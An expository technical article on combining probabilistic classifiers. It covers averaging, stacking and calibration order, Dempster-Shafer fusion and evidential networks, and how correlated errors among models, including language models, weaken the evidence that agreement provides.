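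The geometric mean, 0.79, is roughly right if all three classifiers use the same evidence and each misjudges it by a random amount. Taking the geometric mean amounts to averaging the log odds, which cancels some of the random error and counts the shared evidence only once.

The product of 0.98 is right if the prior is 0.5, each classifier is calibrated, and each uses separate evidence, such as a scan, a blood test and a tissue sample whose errors are unrelated. If the three classifiers all use the same scan, the product counts one piece of evidence three times.

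Most real sources fall between full overlap and full independence. With a prior of 0.5, the geometric mean gives fused odds equal to the product of the individual odds raised to the power 1/3, and the normalised product uses a power of 1. The fused odds reach the treatment threshold of 4 to 1 at a power of about 0.35, so a small amount of separate evidence is enough to justify treating this patient, provided the individual probabilities can be trusted.

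### Why an average of calibrated probabilities is too cautious

Averaging is by far the most popular of these rules. But Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example in which two classifiers each assign every patient a probability of either 0.25 or 0.75, and all four combinations are equally common.

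| The two probabilities | Share of patients | Share of them who are ill | Average | Product (prior 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both 0.25 | 1/4 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| one of each | 1/2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| both 0.75 | 1/4 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Each of the two classifiers is calibrated on its own. When the first gives a patient a 0.75 probability of being ill, 75% of such patients are ill. The second also gives 0.75 for half of these patients, all of whom are ill, and a different score for the other half, of whom 50% are ill. When both give 0.75, the average is still 0.75, although every one of these patients is ill. If the treatment threshold is 0.80, an operator who sees only the average treats none of them. Multiplying the probabilities and renormalizing gives 0.90, which is closer but still too low, because the two scores are not conditionally independent.

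A formula from Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, explains why the error is towards caution. Let $\bar p$ be the average for a case and V the variance of the members' probabilities around it. If every member is calibrated, the formula becomes

$$E[(\bar p - Y)^2] = E[\bar p(1-\bar p)] - 2E[V]$$

The left side is the average's actual Brier score. The first term on the right is the score it would have if it were calibrated. The actual score is better than that if the members ever disagree, so the average is underconfident, and more disagreement makes it more underconfident. In the example above, the actual score is 0.156 and the calibrated score would be 0.219.

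Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, studied forecasts of quantities such as temperature as well as of yes-or-no events. They found that averaging tends to spread a forecast out. This helps explain why averaging works well when the members are overconfident, since the extra spread partly offsets their overconfidence.

When they don't cancel, developers can correct the average. Ranjan and Gneiting proposed passing it through the cumulative beta distribution, an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Setting both to 1 leaves the average unchanged. Setting both to 2 raises the running example's 0.77 to 0.86, which is above the treatment threshold. Developers fit the two numbers, and a weight for each member, to past cases. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) says the method can combine both calibrated and uncalibrated sources. *Combining predictive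 distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) notes that it is still less common than the plain average.

Averaging can remove information that no correction of the average can restore. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as 0.5 and 0.5, but the two pairs may belong to patients with very different risks. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado proved in 2026 that an average of calibrated scores is calibrated only if the frequency of illness, given all the models' scores, depends only on their average. In their simulation, two models that each used one of two inputs were nearly calibrated, but their average was much less so.

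### Learning the combination

When only the members' probabilities are available, the best possible fused value is the frequency of illness among patients with the same set of probabilities. Gneiting and Ranjan point out that pooling the underlying information would be better still but is often impossible, for instance because companies keep their data confidential.

Stacking estimates that frequency from data. Developers use the members' outputs as the inputs of a second classifier and train it on cases with known outcomes that they did not use to train the members. A common choice for the second classifier is logistic regression, which can take this form:

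$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = b + \sum_{i} a_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is member i's probability, q is the fused probability, and training sets the weights $a_i$ and the constant b. If every weight is 1/L and b is 0, this is the geometric mean. If every weight is 1 and b is −(L − 1) times the log of the prior odds, it is the product rule. The trained values can fall anywhere between these two cases, so nobody has to decide in advance how much the members' evidence overlaps. Training can also give an unreliable member less weight, and it corrects some miscalibration.

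The second classifier should be simple. Kuncheva and colleagues explain that good members produce nearly identical outputs crowded near 0 and 1, which breaks standard methods that assume bell-shaped data. A flexible combiner can also need more cases than are available. For example, the behaviour-knowledge space method keeps a table with a cell for every combination of labels the members can give, and looks up the most common class in the matching cell. With eight classifiers and five classes, the table has 5⁸ = 390,625 cells, and most will be empty in any medical data set.

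Learned weights also depend on the conditions in which developers collected the cases. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, fused pairs of models on 14 data sets. One model in each pair had standard training, and the other had training designed to keep it accurate in new conditions, such as satellite images from another region. Weights tuned for accuracy in the original conditions gave 72.1% accuracy in the new ones. Calibrating both models and then taking a plain average gave 74.7%. The two methods were about equally accurate in the original conditions, so a test there would not have revealed the difference.

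### Calibrating before or after fusion

Developers can calibrate each classifier before fusing their outputs, or fuse first and calibrate the result. Most of the evidence comes from deep ensembles, which average the probabilities of neural networks trained from different random starting points. Each network reaches a different solution, and Rahaman and Thiery describe the average as a crude but practical substitute for weighting every possible network by how well it explains the data.

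In 2020 they tested both orders on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| System | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks, uncalibrated | 70.8% | 9.8% |
| Their average | 78.4% | 5.9% |
| Single networks, each calibrated | 70.8% | 2.1% |
| Average of the calibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2% |
| Average, calibrated afterwards | 78.4% | 3.4% |

The ensemble's calibration was more than twice as bad when every network was calibrated as when all were left overconfident. Larger ensembles don't solve the problem. In another test, which used only 1,000 training images and a technique that blends pairs of images and makes networks underconfident, calibration error rose from 7.3% for one network to 13.9% for fifteen. The Brier score improved over the same range, from 0.464 to 0.432, so judging the ensemble by that score alone would have missed its worse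 calibration.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, explain why averaging calibrated members rarely produces a calibrated ensemble. An ensemble's confidence in its label cannot exceed the average confidence of the members in their own labels. If the members are calibrated, that average equals their average accuracy, so an ensemble that is more accurate than its members must be underconfident. On the CIFAR-100 figures above, perfectly calibrated members would have had an average confidence of 70.8%, so an ensemble with 78.4% accuracy would be underconfident by at least 7.6 percentage points.

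Wu and Gales ran their own test on the same photographs, applying temperature scaling either to the members before averaging them or to their average, and found that the order mattered much less.

| Network design | Ensemble accuracy | Error, no calibration | Error, scaled before averaging | Error, scaled after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 49% | 11.55% | 3.24% | 2.19% |
| DenseNet-100 | 81% | 2.54% | 2.08% | 1.83% |
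| DenseNet-121 | 83% | 1.58% | 1.62% | 1.56% |
| Wide ResNet | 83% | 3.22% | 1.88% | 1.82% |

Scaling afterwards was at least as good as scaling first for every design, but the difference was clearly larger than the variation between runs only for LeNet, an old and inaccurate design. For DenseNet-121, calibration made almost no difference in either order. Accurate networks probably disagree less, and under Rahaman and Thiery's formula, less disagreement means less underconfidence.

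The case for calibrating members first is stronger when they are of different kinds. If one model is far more overconfident than the other, its extreme probabilities dominate the average even when it is wrong. Kumar and colleagues found that calibrating both models before averaging raised accuracy from 73.1% to 74.7% in new conditions and from 89.4% to 90.0% in the original conditions. These accuracy gains don't show that the fused confidence was calibrated. The individual models were not calibrated in the new conditions, where their calibration errors averaged 11.3% and 6.8% even after calibration on the original data.

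The two findings are compatible. When members differ in design, calibrating them first puts them on a common scale, so that each has a fair influence on the label. Calibrating the fused output afterwards corrects the displayed number. Members of the same design need only the second step.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that scaling the members first works better when conditions change, which complicates this advice. A plausible reason is that averaging calibrated members leaves some underconfidence, which offsets the overconfidence that unfamiliar images cause. On images with added noise, Rahaman and Thiery did reduce calibration error from 15.1% to 1.7% by scaling after averaging. But they compared this only with uncalibrated systems, and their training technique had already made the networks underconfident.

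### Does fusion beat the best single classifier?

For any set of members, calibrated or not, the Brier score of their averaged probabilities equals their mean Brier score minus E[V], the average variance between them. The average's score is therefore never worse than the members' mean score, but it can be worse than the best member's. If one classifier scores 0.05 and two others score 0.25 each, their mean is 0.18, and the variance would have to exceed 0.13 for the average to beat the first classifier.

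The evidence on whether combining predictions improves accuracy seems contradictory. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* quotes a 1989 review by Robert Clemen, which described the results as "virtually unanimous" in showing that it does. Rothe, Kudszus and Söffker (2019), in *Does Classifier Fusion Improve the Overall Performance?*, found nearly the opposite. They trained eight classifiers on each of 15 data sets, including heart recordings and engine noise, and fused all eight using each of seven methods. Of the 105 fused systems, 92 were less accurate than the best single classifier for that data set, seven were equally accurate and six were better.

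The loss depended heavily on the method. Logistic regression, a form of stacking, lost 0.95 percentage points on average and was the best method, alone or tied, on 12 of the 15 data sets. Majority vote lost 6.9 points. The behaviour-knowledge space lost 16.4 on average and 48.3 on a set of 60 meat samples in five classes, where its huge table was almost empty. The worst method, which ranks each class by the best position any classifier gives it, lost 27.2.

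The comparison put fusion at a disadvantage. Rothe and colleagues used every classifier at its default settings, and two of the eight were clustering methods, which group similar cases without using the labels. A majority vote gives such weak classifiers the same weight as the strongest one. A hospital also can't be sure in advance which of eight classifiers will perform best. Still, the study is good evidence against adding classifiers to a system merely because they are available.

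Deep ensembles avoid this problem because their members are about equally good. In Rahaman and Thiery's test, the single networks all had accuracies close to 70.8%, so the ensemble's 78.4% beat even the best of them. Fusing different designs may add little once each design has its own ensemble. When Wu and Gales fused ensembles of four different designs with learned weights, accuracy rose only from 83.45% for the best design to 83.75%. On the German Credit loan data, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado fused a logistic regression with a random forest (a set of decision trees). Averaging and stacking both gave a Brier score of 0.17 and a log loss of 0.52, the same as the forest alone.

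Rothe and colleagues suggest that fusion is still worthwhile as protection in situations the developers did not train for, but their experiment did not include any. Kumar and colleagues tested the calibrated pair on 11 natural changes, such as new regions or animal species. The pair averaged 74.5% accuracy, against 72.3% for the more robust model and 65.2% for the standard one. But the pair did worse than the robust model alone on three data sets built to reverse a misleading cue. For example, water backgrounds that had appeared with water birds now appeared with land birds.

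## Belief functions for sources that conflict or do not know

As with the two urns described earlier, a probability of 0.5 can rest on plenty of evidence or hardly any. It can also result from conflicting sources. If one sensor gives a radar contact a 0.9 probability of being hostile and another gives it a 0.9 probability of being friendly, averaging and multiplying both produce 0.5. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer developed into a general framework in 1976, separates these cases by allowing some of a source's belief to remain uncommitted.

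### Mass on sets of classes

A mass function divides a total of 1 among sets of classes, whereas a probability distribution divides it among single classes. Mass on the set "rock or sand" supports the pair without favouring either member. Mass on the set of all classes represents ignorance.

In *Human Experts Fusion for Image Classification*, Martin and Osswald (2008) apply belief functions to sonar images of the seabed. If an expert labels a small patch "rock" with a certainty of 0.6, Martin and Osswald assign a mass of 0.6 to rock and 0.4 to the set of all classes. A probability distribution would have to divide the 0.4 among individual classes, although the expert has no evidence for doing so.

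Two numbers describe the support for a claim A. Belief is the total mass on sets that lie entirely within A, and plausibility is the total mass on sets that overlap with A:

$$\text{Bel}(A)=\sum_{\emptyset\neq X\subseteq A} m(X)\qquad\qquad \text{Pl}(A)=\sum_{X\cap A\neq\emptyset} m(X)$$

For the expert's patch, rock has a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 1, while sand has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.4. With only two classes, strong evidence for even odds puts a mass of 0.5 on each, so each class has a belief and a plausibility of 0.5. With no evidence, all the mass is on "any class", so each class has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

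An operator still needs one probability to use the action threshold. A common method, the pignistic probability, divides the mass on each set equally among its members and gives 0.5 in both of these cases.

### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's example

To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies every mass from the first by every mass from the second and gives each product to the classes that the two sets share. If the sets share no class, the product counts as conflict, written κ. The rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest:

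$$m(A)=\frac{1}{1-\kappa}\sum_{X\cap Y=A} m_1(X)\,m_2(Y)\qquad\qquad \kappa=\sum_{X\cap Y=\emptyset} m_1(X)\,m_2(Y)$$

In Martin and Osswald's example, a second expert thinks the patch is half rock and half sand, which puts a mass of 0.5 on a third class, "mixed", and the other 0.5 on the set of all classes.

| | Second expert: mixed, 0.5 | Second expert: any class, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: rock, 0.6 | conflict, 0.30 | rock, 0.30 |
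| First expert: any class, 0.4 | mixed, 0.20 | any class, 0.20 |

Dividing by 1 − 0.30 gives 0.43 for rock, 0.29 for mixed and 0.29 for any class.

Lotfi Zadeh showed that Dempster's rule can give misleading results when sources conflict strongly. In his example, one doctor assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour, while another assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and its mass before rescaling is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict, which the rule discards. Rescaling then gives the tumour a mass of 1, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

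One reply is that ordinary probability gives the same answer. When all the mass is on single classes, Dempster's rule is the normalised product with equal priors, so a class that either source rates at zero gets zero in the result. If each doctor is right to rule out the other's favoured diagnosis, only a tumour is left. If each doctor instead moves 0.001 of the mass from their own favoured diagnosis to the other's, the tumour's share falls from 100% to about 5%.

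Another reply is to discount each source for unreliability before combining them. A source that is 90% reliable keeps 90% of each mass, and the remaining 10% goes to "any class". *Dissecting uncertainty-based fusion techniques for maritime anomaly detection* (Jousselme and Pallotta, 2015) mentions discounting as a way to extend a ship-tracking system. Developers can estimate a classifier's reliability from its past errors, but a doctor or an intelligence source may not have a long enough record.

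Martin and Osswald describe other rules for handling the conflict. One leaves it on the empty set, where it can mean that the true class is missing from the list. Another, proportional redistribution, returns each part of the conflict to the classes that caused it, in proportion to their masses.

| Method | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Remaining mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule, or product with equal priors | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
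| Dempster's rule, both doctors 90% reliable | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.05 on any class |
| Proportional redistribution | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0003 | none |
| Conflict left on the empty set | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 conflict |

Discounting seems the best default because it requires developers to state why they distrust a source. Even a reliability of 99% would lower the tumour's mass to 0.015. Redistribution gives a sensible ranking, but its near-even split looks the same as the result from two doctors who agree that two diagnoses are about equally likely.

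### Neural networks that output masses

An evidential classifier is a neural network that outputs masses. For each of K classes it produces an amount of evidence $e_k$, which cannot be negative. If E is the total evidence, the mass $b_k$ on class k and the mass u on any class are

$$b_k=\frac{e_k}{E+K}\qquad\qquad u=\frac{K}{E+K}$$

The evidence works like a count of similar past cases. With two classes, 50 units of evidence for each gives u = 0.02, and no evidence gives u = 1. The probability of each class, $b_k + u/K$, is 0.5 in both cases. The network puts mass only on single classes and on "any class", so it cannot represent "rock or sand, but not silt".

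In *Trusted Multi-View Classification*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train one such network for each source, or "view", and fuse their masses with Dempster's rule. A source with u = 1 has no effect on the result, whereas in a plain average it would pull the probability towards even odds. When the researchers added random noise to half of the views, their system stayed far more accurate than four other methods that received all the views joined together.

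The data sets were a weak test of fusing separate sensors. Dempster's rule assumes independent sources, but in five of the six data sets the views were different features computed from the same picture or video, so their errors were probably related. Han and colleagues also removed one view at a time. On a set of face photographs, accuracy fell from 92% to between 84% and 90%, but they did not report whether the stated ignorance rose.

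Zadeh's problem can recur in these systems. Zhang, Wang and colleagues fused classifiers attached to successive layers of one network, using a related rule that also multiplies masses (*Enhancing Adaptive Deep Networks for Image Classification via Uncertainty-aware Decision Fusion*, 2024). If an early classifier was confidently wrong, later ones could hardly correct it, so they added a term that slows the build-up of mass.

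### What determines the stated ignorance

The loss used to train an evidential network usually combines a term that rewards evidence for the right class with a penalty, weighted by λ, that pulls the total evidence towards zero. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, objected that settings such as λ make the stated epistemic uncertainty largely arbitrary.

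Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in the earlier proofs but strengthened the objection. For several common versions of the loss, they proved that an ideally trained network assigns a total evidence of 1/λ to every input of the kind it was trained on. The stated ignorance is then

$$u=\frac{K}{K+1/\lambda}$$

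With two classes, λ = 0.1 gives an ignorance of 0.17 and λ = 0.01 gives 0.02. The formula does not include the number of training cases. When Shen and colleagues trained networks on more and more images, accuracy rose but the networks' estimates of epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. The formula does not exactly cover Han and colleagues' system, which penalises only evidence for wrong classes, but the developers still choose the penalty's weight.

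*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) compared the uncertainty reported by evidential networks with a direct measurement. Jürgens and colleagues drew 100 training sets from a known process, trained an ordinary network on each, and recorded how much the predictions varied. The evidential networks' ranges clearly differed from this measured variation, especially where there were no training data. Jürgens and colleagues conclude that the penalty sets an "uncertainty budget" for the training cases as a whole. A higher value for one case than for another may be informative, but a displayed value such as "ignorance: 17%" has no absolute meaning.

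Relative values are enough to flag unfamiliar inputs, and both groups of critics accept that evidential networks can do this well. Defenders build on this ability. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes the penalty as a deliberate way to raise uncertainty near class boundaries and far from the training data. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges the critics' findings and reports that a more flexible distribution reduces the problem in practice.

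Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, concede that u does not vanish as data accumulate. They argue that it instead measures how uncertain the class probabilities are for a particular input, given the trained network. In their tests, u rose as they corrupted images more severely, and so did two standard measures of that uncertainty. This agreement is weak support for their view, because all three measures are computed from the same total evidence and shrink as it grows. The rise with corruption is stronger support, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about missing data.

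Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, instead change the design so that the total evidence is proportional to the number of training cases times an estimate of how common similar inputs were among them. Ignorance then falls as data accumulate and stays high where data are scarce. The table shows how often an unfamiliar input received higher uncertainty than a familiar one, where 0.5 is chance.

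| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Standard evidential network | Density-based version | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | house numbers | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| spectra of galaxies and quasars | spectra of stars | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The repair is a large improvement, but it depends on a good density estimate, which is hard to get from limited data. On the star spectra, the most realistic test, the ensemble still did better, though it needs more computation.

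A faulty sensor may be harder to handle than an unfamiliar object. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) warns that conventional evidential networks can turn random noise into large amounts of spurious evidence. A sensor producing such noise would then dominate the fused result when it should contribute nothing.

Even when all sensors are working, their uncertainty values may not be on a common scale. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?*, point out that doubling all of a network's evidence lowers u without changing which classes it favours, and that training networks separately does not put their evidence on the same scale. In a small experiment, changing only a network's depth changed its u for the same input. A sensor could therefore gain influence because of its network's design.

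They also measured the calibration of ten evidential fusion methods. On the face photographs, Han and colleagues' method was right 91% of the time but had an expected calibration error of 74.5%. A method that accurate has little room to be overconfident, so its confidence must have been far too low. The formula for u is probably part of the reason. With 68 people to tell apart, the right person gets a probability of only 0.60 even with 100 units of evidence for them and none for anyone else.

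Zhang, Xu and colleagues replaced Dempster's rule with a separate network that sees all the sources and assigns their weights. This lowered the average calibration error across eight data sets from 27%, for the best earlier method, to 18%. That error is still too high to show the fused output as a percentage on a safety-critical display without recalibration.

### Showing conflict to the operator

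When sources contradict each other, Dempster's rule can report less ignorance than either source did. Suppose a radar assigns a mass of 0.8 to "hostile" and 0.2 to any class, while an infrared camera assigns 0.8 to "friendly" and 0.2 to any class. The conflict is 0.64. After the rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, each label has a mass of 0.44, and the mass on any class has fallen from 0.2 to 0.11. For evidential networks fused this way, the stated ignorance can never exceed that of the better-informed source, however strongly the sources disagree. An operator who sees only the label probabilities and the ignorance would miss the most important fact about this contact, which is that the sensors disagree.

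Jousselme and Pallotta describe a system that uses conflict to detect anomalies. It compares a ship's position, heading, speed, length and type with five known shipping routes. For each observation, the system assigns mass to the set of routes that fit, then combines these masses without rescaling. If the conflict passes a threshold, the system reports an anomaly instead of a route.

In one of their examples, a source gives a ship a 0.4 chance of being a cargo vessel, 0.3 of being a tanker and 0.3 of being a passenger ship. Cargo vessels use all five routes, but tankers and passenger ships never use routes 1 and 4. Suppose the ship's position now supports a belief of 0.9 in "route 1 or 4" and leaves 0.1 on "any route". The conflict is (0.3 + 0.3) × 0.9 = 0.54. Dempster's rule would discard this conflict and favour route 1 or 4, but a coastguard operator may care most about the possibility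 that a tanker is on a route tankers never use.

Operators should also respond differently to ignorance and conflict. If ignorance is high, another look with a better sensor may be enough to classify the ship. The operator who sees high conflict should first ask whether a sensor has failed, the ship is transmitting a false identity, the two sensors are tracking different objects, or the true class is missing from the list. Jousselme and Pallotta compared their designs only on paper, so they offer no evidence that operators who see the conflict make better decisions.

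The conflict κ depends on how developers define the classes. In the seabed example, the conflict of 0.30 disappears if "rock" means "at least some rock", because a mixed patch then fits both experts' labels. κ can also be above zero when sources agree completely. If two sources both put 0.5 on "hostile" and 0.5 on "friendly", their conflict is 0.5. An operator can tell this apart from a real contradiction only if the display shows each source's masses next to the conflict.

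## How much agreement between models proves

Agreement between classifiers is reassuring mainly when they make their mistakes independently. Suppose three classifiers, each usually right, all label a scan "tumour". If their errors are independent, the verdict seems almost certain. The operator can see that the classifiers agree, and developers can count how often each is right, but independence is much harder to observe.

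### Once in 730 or once in 17

Take a task with two classes and three classifiers that each err on 10% of cases, whichever class is the true one. If their errors are conditionally independent, as the product rule assumes, all three are wrong on 0.1³ = 0.001 of cases and all right on 0.9³ = 0.729, and on the rest they disagree. The chance that a unanimous verdict is wrong is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.729}=\frac{1}{730}$$

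The product rule gives the same answer, because three odds of 9 to 1 multiply to 729 to 1.

Now suppose that 5% of cases defeat all three classifiers at once, perhaps because some harmless cysts look just like tumours on this kind of scan. Each classifier still errs on 10% of cases overall, so its other errors make up another 5%. If those errors fall independently on the remaining 95% of cases, the error rate there is q = 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, and the chance that a unanimous verdict is wrong becomes

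$$\frac{0.05+0.95q^3}{0.05+0.95q^3+0.95(1-q)^3}\approx\frac{0.050}{0.858}\approx\frac{1}{17}$$

These two situations would look the same in the classifiers' individual test results. The table adds two milder situations. Error correlation is 0 when two classifiers err independently and 1 when they err on exactly the same cases.

| Cases that always defeat all three | Error correlation | Unanimous verdict wrong | Majority verdict wrong |
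|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | once in 730 | 2.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | once in 371 | 2.8% |
| 1% | 0.09 | once in 70 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 0.47 | once in 17 | 5.8% |

Even a correlation of 0.09 between the models' errors makes a unanimous verdict about ten times as likely to be wrong. Majority voting is less affected, and still cuts the error rate from 10% to 5.8% with 5% shared failures.

Adding classifiers does not make a unanimous verdict more reliable. With ten classifiers that all fail together on 5% of cases, a unanimous verdict is wrong about once in 12. Ordinary cases produce full agreement less often as classifiers are added, because any one of them can err, while the cases that mislead all of them still produce it every time.

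Classifiers can also fail together without sharing any flaw, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half the cases are easy, with a 1% error rate, and half are hard, with a 19% error rate, for an average of 10%. Even if errors are independent within each half, a unanimous verdict from three classifiers is wrong about once in 220.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Safety engineers faced this problem long before machine learning was common. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and the versions vote on each output. If the versions fail independently, joint failures should be extremely rare. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of that assumption.

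Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, under instructions not to discuss them. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and each had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

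Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas about 126 would be expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching doesn't seem to be the reason. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one had forgotten that three points on a line can form an angle of either 0° or 180°. One explanation that Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are harder, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

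The experiment covered one small program. Knight and Leveson concluded that reliability calculations must allow for dependent failures, not that voting is useless. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that these critics had misdescribed their work.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of 69 attempts in three programming languages, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many contained the same mistake, using the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

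Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio of the 48 programs, and the mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for trios. About 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs, but the rest failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419 times. It looks as if one block of about 419 inputs made a large group of programs fail, so voting could not protect a trio with two members from that group.

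### Shared errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In another collection of 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

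Random picking is a generous baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. And with only two classes the measure is useless, since two wrong classifiers always agree. What matters then is whether they are wrong on the same cases. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure of this, called error consistency:

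$$\kappa=\frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is the share of cases on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{exp}$ is the share expected from their accuracies if their errors were independent. For two classifiers that are each 90% accurate, $c_{exp}$ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. With 5% shared failures, $c_{obs}$ is 0.905, so κ is 0.47, the same as the error correlation in the table.

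Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that it counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the models' probabilities. They applied it to 130 language models, comparing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. As models improve, therefore, each is more likely to be right, but it becomes less safe to assume that they err independently.

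In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, taking the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. Some of the items have no clear answer, so part of the 9.1% may be open to dispute. But ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because the error correlation was slightly higher on a different test with definite answers (0.44 against 0.39).

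Agreement was still worth something. The majority verdict was right on 90.9% of the unanimous items but on only 63.1% of the others.

Kohli summarises dependence as an effective number of votes. For k models with an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$,

$$n_{eff}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked product data with 21 combinations of models and prompts, also arrives at about 2.6.

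Newer models seem no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked leading models from three companies to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their average error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. That is close to the example with 5% shared failures. The majority vote was right on 93.3% of items, barely better than the models' average of 92%.

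Agreement among repeated answers from a single model is even weaker evidence than agreement between models. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight answers to each question, apparently all from the same model, were unanimous on more than half of the questions in three medical test sets. Between 13% and 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

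### Where the dependence comes from

The image itself may cause models to make the same error. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five neural network designs to diagnose skin lesions from photographs. All five misdiagnosed the same 823 images, where chance would have produced between 0 and 3 such images. This comparison assumes that every image is equally hard, so it can't show whether the shared errors come from flaws in the networks or from difficult images.

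Six experienced dermatologists reviewed 190 of the difficult images and 80 easy ones. They diagnosed 29.6% of the difficult images and 66.2% of the easy ones correctly. Poor image quality, such as blur, explained some of the difficulty. Another reader, human or machine, would probably misdiagnose many of the same images.

A sensor can also fail to record the difference between two classes. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) used ten methods, from a random forest to recent neural networks, to classify land cover in an aerial image that records 204 wavelengths per pixel. Every method misclassified the same 1,156 pixels in all five training runs. In the run they examined closely, 83% of the wrong answers on pixels that every method missed came from mistaking one particular class for another. The recorded light probably doesn't separate these two classes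 well. Blurred field boundaries can't be the cause, because the two classes never lie next to each other in the scene.

Training can make models' errors dependent even when the inputs are clear. Cino and colleagues trained all their networks first on the same large collection of everyday photographs and then on the same lesion images. If the people who labelled such images shared a misconception, every network would learn it. Kim and colleagues found that language models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, made more similar errors.

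Using models from different companies is a weak remedy for correlated errors. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Kohli found a much smaller gap, 0.44 against 0.39, and each of the three most correlated pairs in that panel combined models from different companies.

### Estimating dependence from held-out cases

Developers can measure how dependent the members' errors are by running all the members on cases with known outcomes that none of them saw in training, and recording which members err on which cases. The simplest and most useful measure is the error rate on cases where all members agreed, which requires no assumption about independence.

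A small test can reveal a high error rate among unanimous verdicts. If they were wrong once in 17, 50 unanimous cases would all be correct less than 5% of the time. By the same standard, supporting a claim of one error in 730 takes about 2,200 unanimous cases with no errors. Life-critical software requires far lower failure rates, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level.

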